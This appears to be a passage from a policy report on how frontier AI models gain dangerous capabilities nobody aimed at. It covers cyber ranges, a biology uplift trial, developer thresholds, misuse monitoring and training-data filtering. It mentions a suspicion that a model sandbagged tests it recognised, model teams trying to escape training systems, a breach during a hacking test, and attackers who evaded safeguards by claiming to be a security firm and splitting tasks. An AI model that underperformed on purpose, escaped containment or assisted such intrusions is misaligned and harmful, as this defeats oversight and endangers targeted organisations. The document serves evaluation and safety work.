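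Only an intervention can distinguish between these explanations. When Hu and colleagues trained a single starting model in different ways, training on mathematics and code did not improve results on knowledge-heavy tests. Yet tests of knowledge, mathematics and code all contributed to the general factor that Ruan and colleagues found across models. Both results can be right if pretraining on more data improves all these skills together and later training on code does not.

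Ruan and colleagues offer some evidence for this account. They found that within each model family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Models in a family share a developer and much of their training method, and differ mainly in size and computing power, so differences between companies cannot explain the pattern. But a larger training run may also include more text about every subject, so the pattern does not isolate the effect of transfer between subjects.

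For a developer worried about unplanned capabilities, that distinction matters less during pretraining than afterwards. Enlarging pretraining to build a better assistant may also give the model hazardous knowledge, whether through transfer or simply through more text about hazardous subjects. If the developer later adds reinforcement learning on code, the correlations from 2024 are poor evidence that the model will also improve at biology.

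### From a corporate network to an industrial control system

The closest extension of ordinary hacking is an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical processes in places such as power stations and factories. The AI Security Institute built two cyber ranges, or simulated networks for practising attacks. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which has seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

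| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version reported in May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The newer version of Mythos Preview did better on both ranges, as one would expect if they depend on the same skill. But the samples are small, and if the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five by chance. The result on Cooling Tower is more striking because the AI Security Institute had never seen a model complete it before.

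Cooling Tower also tests ordinary IT skills. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's IT sections, so the institute warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. By the same reasoning, some of the newer version's later success must have come from better IT skills. But the newer version also carried out the industrial part of the attack, which is evidence that hacking skill extends to industrial systems in a simulation. Evaluators could isolate industrial skill by starting a model inside the control system and comparing its success there with its success on a corporate network.

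Both ranges were easy targets because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute has since built harder ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated research company with automated protection on its computers and no deliberately planted attack route. In results published in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models used protocol analysis, cryptography and knowledge of operating systems, and built or repaired their own tools.

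The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and one important Windows defence, and no security team was watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, going from no successes to success in every run is a large change between two generations of models. Zero Energy is another corporate network, so it adds evidence about the depth of cyber skill but not about industrial systems.

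Skills within computer security have also improved unevenly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compared the same two generations. Average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, while success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. A shortage of hard questions cannot explain the difference, because evasion scores had far more room to rise. If two skills used in the same attack can improve at such different rates, a score for one cyber skill is an unsafe guide even to other cyber skills.

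### Written biology tests and a laboratory trial

Biology is a harder test of the argument because people have to apply the knowledge by hand to living material. Models do very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test to assess a newer model, counts 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting images. Human experts answered 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly. The report places Beam among the highest-scoring models on those questions, but cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry it out from start to finish.

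A randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All had internet access and a fully equipped laboratory but no written protocols, and one of the two groups also had leading language models without the usual filters on dangerous biology. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

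The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial found no sign that the models helped novices complete the whole sequence, but so few people finished that it could not rule out a substantial effect.

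The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with model access would finish. At the low rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

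Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the language-model group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks and estimated that access to a model multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

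The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the language-model group completed each step except the final one in assembling DNA, where the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which nine steps improve but a bottleneck limits the overall result. Here, though, the bottleneck was partly a weakness of the models themselves, and better models could remove it.

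The gap between written tests and the laboratory may be partly due to how beginners use models. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Two in five participants in the language-model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle a flask conveys tacit knowledge that text does not.

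The trial's other main limitation is its age. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. By December 2026 even GPT-5 was more than a year old. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, two steps that would make a real project harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst risk from leading models.

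The UK government was more confident about laboratory uplift. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* claims that AI systems were helping non-experts do laboratory work they could not do before. The announcement gives no figures, so it is hard to compare with a randomised trial. The two are compatible if "laboratory work" means separate tasks such as growing cells, but the trial does not support the claim for a whole viral workflow.

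Neither source shows whether biological uplift has risen along with coding skill, because that requires comparing older and newer models. Researchers could repeat the trial with a third group that uses current models. Developers have instead turned to tests without human novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two. In one, a model attempts simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. In the other, it invents new methods for computational biology. Coding skill should transfer well to both because the work takes place on a computer. Good results would therefore not show that a model can help a person do physical laboratory work, although they would matter more if automated laboratories became widely available.

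### Chemistry

Public evidence on chemistry is much more limited. *Safetywashing* reports a correlation of 0.81 between hazardous chemical knowledge and general ability, but it used written questions and models from 2024. The AI Security Institute's comparison of models with expert chemists, described earlier, is more recent but also used written questions.

No public trial comparable to that of Hong and colleagues appears to exist for chemistry. The MegaSyn experiment is not a substitute because it did not involve a general-purpose model. Company reports add little because they often combine chemistry with biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one category for biological and chemical capabilities, but its headings for the tests behind the High and Critical levels mention only biology. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the combined rating about whether a model's chemistry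 has improved. The safest conclusion is that written chemical knowledge rises with general ability, but its effect on practical chemistry is unknown.

### Unequal gains in one model

Comparing two versions of one company's model avoids some problems of comparing models from many developers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about ten weeks after it began to release GPT-6 Astra. The newer version was better at exploiting software. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, in which GPT-6 Astra ran its own code in 31.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 53.5%. On Zero Energy, where both versions always succeeded, the median time for a run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the cost fell from $429 to $168.

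Biology did not show a similar jump. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested the model before its release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own biology results similarly, as a slight decline on the tests for OpenAI's High level and small net progress on the tests for its Critical level.

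One would expect this pattern if biology has a lower weight than cyber and general ability rose only a little. It would also occur if general ability did not rise at all and OpenAI had trained the model specifically on security tasks. Scores in a field such as mathematics would help distinguish the two explanations, because a general improvement should raise them and security training should do much less.

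The biology scores could also understate the change. A model that already does very well on a test has little room to improve. Refusals can lower scores too, but they are a less likely explanation here because SecureBio had access to a version without biological safeguards. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have deliberately underperformed, because OpenAI found more signs than before that it recognised when someone was testing it, but he has no direct evidence for this. Even with these doubts, GPT-6.2 Astra is a good recent counterexample to the idea that a large gain in cyber capability must come with a visible gain in biology.

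### The dates at which models reached thresholds

Capability thresholds appear to offer a simpler record of uneven progress. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or, above that, Critical.

| Date | OpenAI's decision | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Treated a model as High | Biology and chemistry |
| February 2026 | Treated a model as High | Cyber |
| August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased | Cyber |
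| September 2026 | Named GPT-6 Astra as Critical | Cyber |
| November 2026 | Rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cyber, and High in biology and chemistry | Both |

Biology and chemistry reached High seven months before cyber. Cyber reached Critical seven months later, while biology and chemistry were still at High 16 months after their first designation. Even within a single domain, Anthropic's September 2026 model reached the company's first chemical and biological threshold but not its second. These results are evidence against the claim that all dangerous capabilities cross their thresholds together.

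They are much weaker evidence about how fast the capabilities grew. High in biology and High in cyber don't represent equal skill, because each company defines its levels by the harm that might follow. If the threshold were lower in one domain, models would reach it sooner even if both skills rose at the same speed. The levels are also broad, so models could improve considerably at biology after July 2025 without reaching Critical.

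Another problem is that companies sometimes designate a model as a precaution, as OpenAI did when it first treated models as High in each domain. A precautionary designation means that the company could not confidently rule out the capability, not that it found it. Suppose that missing a dangerous capability would be ten times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. The company should then add safeguards whenever it thinks the chance that the model has the capability is above one in eleven, or about 9%. That policy is sensible, but many models designated under it would not have the capability.

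Precaution can also make domains look more closely linked than they are. If a new model does well on general tests, a company may become more cautious about biology and cyber at the same time, before it has good evidence on either. Weak tests have a similar effect, because once models answer nearly every question, evaluators can no longer use the test to rule out dangerous capabilities, and a company may designate a model as high-risk for that reason.

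GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating shows how the evidence can change while a company is deciding. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out the Critical level. The September finding deserves more weight than the August warning because it drew on public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

A model can qualify as Critical if it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The later Zero Energy results gave stronger support to the rating, because the model broke into a hardened network by a route nobody had planted. However, that network was missing a Windows defence and had no security team, so it was less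 protected than a well-defended real one.

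## How evaluators and developers look for capabilities nobody aimed at

A capability threshold helps only in domains the developer has already named. Evaluators and developers combine four methods to find dangerous skills that nobody trained for: they test every new model on a fixed list of hazardous domains, use general capability scores to decide when to test more closely, have experts run open-ended searches for what the model can do against real targets, and watch for misuse after release. Attacks on wireless networks are a useful check on all four methods because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not list wireless security as a separate domain.

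### Testing a fixed list of domains

The developer begins with a threat model, an account of how someone could use AI to cause severe harm in a particular domain. It uses this account to set a threshold, then chooses tests that should indicate whether a model has reached it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company runs automated tests first, and a model that reaches a preset score on one may have crossed the threshold. An internal committee then reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

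Evaluators can miss a capability even in a listed domain if their test doesn't bring it out. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that some had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, according to the public log of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies. All twelve explain how the company will update its policy, but only seven cover how to bring out a model's full capabilities.

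The lists differ more than one might expect. The comparison below covers OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Domains with thresholds | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
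| How the company chooses domains | Five published criteria | Criteria that it must state in its Risk Reports | A process of "systematic risk identification" |

OpenAI tracks a domain if it can trace a plausible path to severe harm and measure the relevant capability. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because it judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list of "research categories", partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

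Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The original domains, set in May 2024, were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The two companies had similar models and access to much the same research, so their lists depend on what each company counts as severe and measurable, as well as on what the models can do.

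Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skill, although it has no cyber threshold. A company can therefore consider a capability dangerous enough to withhold a model without having a threshold for it. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, and the company handles others through separate rules, so the lack of a cyber threshold does not mean that it ignores cyber attacks. Its threshold for automated research is written broadly, with energy, robotics and weapons development among the examples. For now, though, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

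OpenAI's requirement that a capability be measurable creates a similar problem. Wanting a good test before setting a threshold is reasonable, but probably nobody will have built one for a capability they didn't expect.

### How the frameworks deal with unforeseen risks

The first draft of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, made the search for "unknown-unknowns" one of its five key elements. The 2025 version has no such section. OpenAI now reviews its list of risks periodically, or when it learns something significant, and studies the research categories in the meantime. These categories are useful additions, but they cover risks that someone has already named, including nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a test than in real use.

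OpenAI also applies the framework to minor updates of a model if their capabilities rise unexpectedly, but someone has to notice the rise first. A critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for including very little about the tests, which readers have to look for in the reports on individual models.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misaligned models is limited, partly because "threat modeling is sufficient", but lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Outsiders can therefore dispute whether the list of assessed risks is complete. Their access is limited because the policy automatically requires a full external review only if the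 report covers highly capable models and leaves out significant information.

Google DeepMind combines its search for new risks with early-warning tests. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains to its existing critical capability levels. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

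The latest versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks appear to be those from July and April, respectively. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI is replacing its framework, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the finished replacement by December. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but GPT-6 Astra apparently reached that level before the update.

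### European and US guidance

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to requiring a search beyond the list. The code, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, it names four risks that a company must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

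A company that signs the code must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how people will use it. The code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The company still decides which of the risks it finds are large enough to count, so it could consider wireless attacks and set them aside.

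The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary draft guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The second draft, from January 2025, takes the term "dual-use foundation model" from the executive order that President Trump revoked that month. The draft recommends that developers write threat profiles describing who might misuse a model, for what purpose and how. It also recommends that they estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before training it, partly from the performance of earlier models, and continue to collect evidence of misuse after release. It includes more detailed advice on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

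A threat profile is much more specific than a domain. An example would be "a criminal near an office who wants to enter its wireless network", which would lead an evaluator directly to the missing test. But NIST leaves developers to write the profiles, so someone still has to think of that threat.

All these lists include biological weapons, and all but Anthropic's include cyber attacks. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the documents influenced one another. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Regulation has also influenced the companies. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices meet the EU code and Californian law. If the companies overlooked a domain at the start, regulators who borrowed from their lists could easily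 overlook it too.

### What the "cyber" category covers

As written, OpenAI's cyber category includes wireless attacks. A model reaches the High level if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A flaw in a Wi-Fi driver or a phone modem would count toward either level.

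The tests cover less than the definition does. Epoch AI combined roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks into its index, and most of them concern web applications, browser engines, operating systems, smart contracts, simulated company networks or hacking puzzles. Only one focuses explicitly on defence. Epoch AI describes none of them as testing Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile networks, although a few are private and may contain such tasks.

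An average over many tests can also hide a large change in one of them. Suppose a cyber score is the average of 20 equally weighted subdomain scores, and a new model's wireless score jumps from 10 to 90 out of 100. If nothing else changes, the overall score rises by four points, which an evaluator could easily mistake for ordinary progress. The overall score wouldn't change if wireless weren't among the 20 subdomains.

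How much this matters depends on the decision the score informs. For a model that OpenAI already rates as Critical, a wireless test would not raise the rating, but it would show whom to warn, since makers of routers, phones and wireless chips may need time to fix their products. For a model that falls just short of High on browsers and servers, strong wireless skill could raise the rating.

### General scores as a trigger for closer tests

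General tests are easy to repeat, so a developer can run them often and begin more demanding tests when the scores rise quickly. Developers don't have to predict which skill will appear, but the method relies on a link between general ability and dangerous capabilities. That link is fairly strong across many models but much less reliable for comparing two leading ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, could help an evaluator decide whether a model needs closer testing, but not which capabilities to test.

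Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin, so that a model that passed the tests would remain below the threshold even if the effective scale of training grew sixfold. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had used observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary.

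The July 2026 policy uses general progress as a trigger in another way. Anthropic will treat its automated research threshold as met if AI progress reaches twice the fastest extended pace Anthropic has seen without major contributions from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of training, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). A trigger this high is suited to detecting a general acceleration, but it would miss a sudden gain in a single skill.

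A forecast within one domain should give earlier warning, but models can outpace these forecasts too. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon outpaced the new rate.

The two estimates leave very different amounts of time to prepare. A tenfold increase in task length takes about 3.3 doublings, or roughly 27 months at the November rate and 16 months at the February rate. A company that needed 18 months to develop safeguards would have been ready in time under the first estimate but not the second. The forecasts were right that capability was rising, but both underestimated the pace. Developers should therefore not plan around the central estimate alone.

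The AI Security Institute's counts of completed steps gave more warning than its records of whether a model finished the attack. No model before Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, the institute's simulated corporate network. But Opus 4.6 had already completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

These scores also depend on how much text the evaluator lets the model process. The institute stopped each run after 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. An attacker with a larger token budget might therefore achieve more with the same model than the trend line suggests.

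Rising scores in early 2026 would have justified closer tests of cyber skill in general, but not of wireless network skills in particular. A developer could add a few simulated wireless tasks to its regular tests as a specific trigger for closer testing, but only if it had already identified wireless as something to test.

### Open-ended search on real targets

In an open-ended search, experts get a version of the model with few or no filters, point it at real systems and follow up on whatever it finds. The search has no predetermined answers, so the results can surprise the people who designed it. Much of what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview in April came from searches like this, and Anthropic's partners then searched their own software.

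Epoch AI collected the partners' accounts. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claimed that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Both Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit. A test that graded each flaw separately could have missed that ability.

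These are the companies' own assessments. They do not compare Mythos Preview with an older model on the same budget, so they are better evidence of what it could do than of how much it had improved on earlier models. They are still useful because Epoch AI found no public benchmark on discovering vulnerabilities that was hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

This method was the most likely to raise the possibility of wireless attacks before Mythos Preview's release, and to some extent it did. In April, Anthropic announced smartphone firmware flaws that it had found through its own search. A phone or router maker could learn from the announcement that firmware was at risk, but not whether the model could reach a device by radio.

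Experts tend to search where they have skill, equipment and permission. Someone who studies browsers is unlikely to use a software-defined radio, and a company searching its own code will examine wireless firmware only if it makes or uses some. A developer can correct for this by inviting specialists from neighbouring fields and giving those who need to transmit radio signals a shielded room. It can also have models search. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems.

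Searching real systems with a capable agent has its own dangers, as the break-in at Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill showed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and GPT-6 Astra's early test results as reasons to strengthen containment during training. A search that begins only when a model is ready for release may be too late to protect against accidents during development.

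### Watching for misuse after release

Some users will try things that no evaluator considered, so developers also monitor how people use their models. In 2024 Anthropic planned a system in which a small, cheap model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would handle cases that needed human judgement.

The second stage is necessary because serious misuse is rare. Suppose ten conversations in ten million are part of a dangerous attack. A first monitor that uses little compute, catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about ten real cases and 10,000 harmless ones. If the stronger model then dismisses 99% of the harmless ones and keeps almost all the real ones, human reviewers receive about 110 conversations, a manageable number. However, each stage can detect only what its designers or training prepared it to flag.

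In the best-known case of such monitoring, Anthropic uncovered an espionage campaign, which it reported in November 2025. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company, and had divided the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

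Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Several security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic had not named the victims or published the technical traces that defenders normally use to look for the same attackers, so outsiders could not check how much the model had done. Critics also pointed out that the group mostly used existing hacking tools, which attackers had automated long before language models. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, suggested that Anthropic was frightening people to get openly available models regulated out of existence.

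The objections are strongest against the 80 to 90% figure, which depends on how one counts the work and on records only Anthropic holds. They give less reason to doubt that the misuse took place, since Anthropic could see the attackers' requests on its own service. The campaign could still have been dangerous without new hacking tools, because an agent that can operate ordinary tools against many organisations at once may save attackers a great deal of labour.

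Cyber attacks were already a well-known risk, but monitoring showed how much of an operation attackers were willing to hand over to an agent sold for writing software. Anthropic wrote that it had expected such capabilities to develop, but that the speed had stood out. It learned this while the campaign was under way, after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

Monitoring cannot reveal a risk before the first release, and it would probably be slow to recognise wireless attacks afterwards. A request to write software for a Wi-Fi adapter could come from an engineer, a student or an intruder, and the transmission happens outside the developer's service. The developer also cannot see how people use an openly available model on their own computers. Monitoring is more useful for the next model, because a cluster of unusual requests about radio firmware would be a good reason to add wireless tests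 before that model comes out.

### The cost of testing every subdomain

Adding wireless security to the list would close one gap, but the same argument applies to cars, satellites, medical devices and electricity meters. If a developer divided its domains into 100 subdomains, released ten models a year and spent two person-weeks testing each model in each subdomain, it would need 2,000 person-weeks a year, or about 43 people working 46 weeks each. A leading AI company could pay for this, but it might struggle to find specialists in 100 fields and to replace each test when models became too good for it.

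Developers already devote considerable resources to safety. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But some tests require more than a small team with computers. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and 153 participants, and nobody could run a study like that in every branch of biology for every model release.

Whether a test is worth its price depends on how likely it is to find something other methods would miss, and on how much harm early discovery would prevent. A $200,000 test with a 1% chance of such a discovery is worth running if the discovery would prevent more than $20 million in damage. If it would prevent $100 billion in damage, a chance of two in a million is enough. By this calculation, a lot of testing is worthwhile, provided the developer can do something useful with the results. But nobody knows the true chance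 of finding a capability that nobody expects. Without an estimate of that chance, almost any test can look worthwhile, and the developer still has to choose which tests to run first.

Screening reduces the work. If a quick test takes one person-day and a thorough one takes 30, testing all 100 subdomains thoroughly takes 3,000 person-days. Running quick tests on all 100, then thorough tests on the ten most worrying, takes 400. However, the quick tests will miss some dangerous skills, or one in five if they detect 80% of them.

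Evaluators can use the premises of the argument for transfer to decide what to test first. A subdomain deserves priority if it uses skills in which the model has just improved, the remaining knowledge is public, and attackers can easily obtain the equipment. Wi-Fi drivers rank near the top on all three criteria. Attacks that depend mainly on the radio link rank lower, and building a nuclear weapon ranks lower still on feasibility, although the possible harm may justify testing it anyway.

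Evaluators can find candidate capabilities to test by taking a known capability and changing one element of the task at a time. A model that exploits a browser on a laptop might also exploit the browser on a phone, then other software on the phone, and then the firmware of its Wi-Fi chip. This method would have led Anthropic to consider the wireless case as soon as it saw Mythos Preview's results on browsers and operating systems. The method requires someone who knows how the neighbouring systems work, but no new theory of AI.

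It will also miss capabilities that are far from anything evaluators have already seen. To check for those, a developer could spend part of its budget testing subdomains chosen at random from the bottom of the ranking. Finding a dangerous capability there would show that the ranking was wrong. Finding nothing is less informative, because even if tests of 30 subdomains from a long list all came back clean, the model could still, at 95% confidence, have dangerous skills in nearly one in ten of the low-ranked subdomains.

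## Safeguards when one capability has many uses

Once tests have revealed a dangerous capability, the developer has to limit its misuse without giving up its benefits. This is hard because legitimate and malicious users may write exactly the same request. For example, a consultant hired by an office's owner to test its Wi-Fi network and someone who wants to break into that network might both ask an agent to help check whether an intruder could get in. Both need to know which settings are weak and what those weaknesses would allow.

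Now suppose that 10,000 people send this request and 100 of them are attackers. A filter based only on the wording will either block the 9,900 legitimate testers along with the attackers or let all 10,000 requests through. Making the filter more accurate would not solve this, because the wording doesn't show who is asking or whether the network's owner has agreed. A claim of permission is weak evidence, since attackers can make it too. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security company.

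A developer can try to keep the relevant knowledge out of the model, screen the requests, or limit who may send them.

### Filtering the training data

A model cannot recall hazardous text that was not in its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much removing such text helps in biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, after filtering different amounts of hazardous material out of the data.

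One version of the filter had two stages. A program searched each document for terms common in hazardous biology papers, and about 92% of pretraining documents passed without further review. A small language model then classified the rest, and the filter removed those labeled hazardous. The second stage used less than 1% as much computing power as training the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data.

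To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues had compared with general ability. The questions cover knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They can be partly answered without that knowledge, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to assess each answer separately, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably suffer.

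The effect of filtering was also hard to reverse. Anyone with a copy of a model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo other safeguards. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much training as other safeguards withstood.

However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones also performed well. An agent that can search the web could therefore make up for some of what its training left out. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which limits the uplift. That is a good reply if the person only needs to find a fact, but it is less convincing if they also need help to understand and apply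 it.

Anthropic's own study, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scored every document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

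(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores on tests of harmless subjects, including code and natural science, did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the hazardous subject, so the study is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a leading model.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose what to remove. Overly strict filters mainly damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on all the data, so Chen and colleagues used it to double-check what a less demanding one had flagged. The model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

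A more precise filter might reduce the side effects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents can shape a model's capabilities at scale with little compute, even if the labels contain errors. Such a filter could remove a few passages from a biology textbook and keep the rest.

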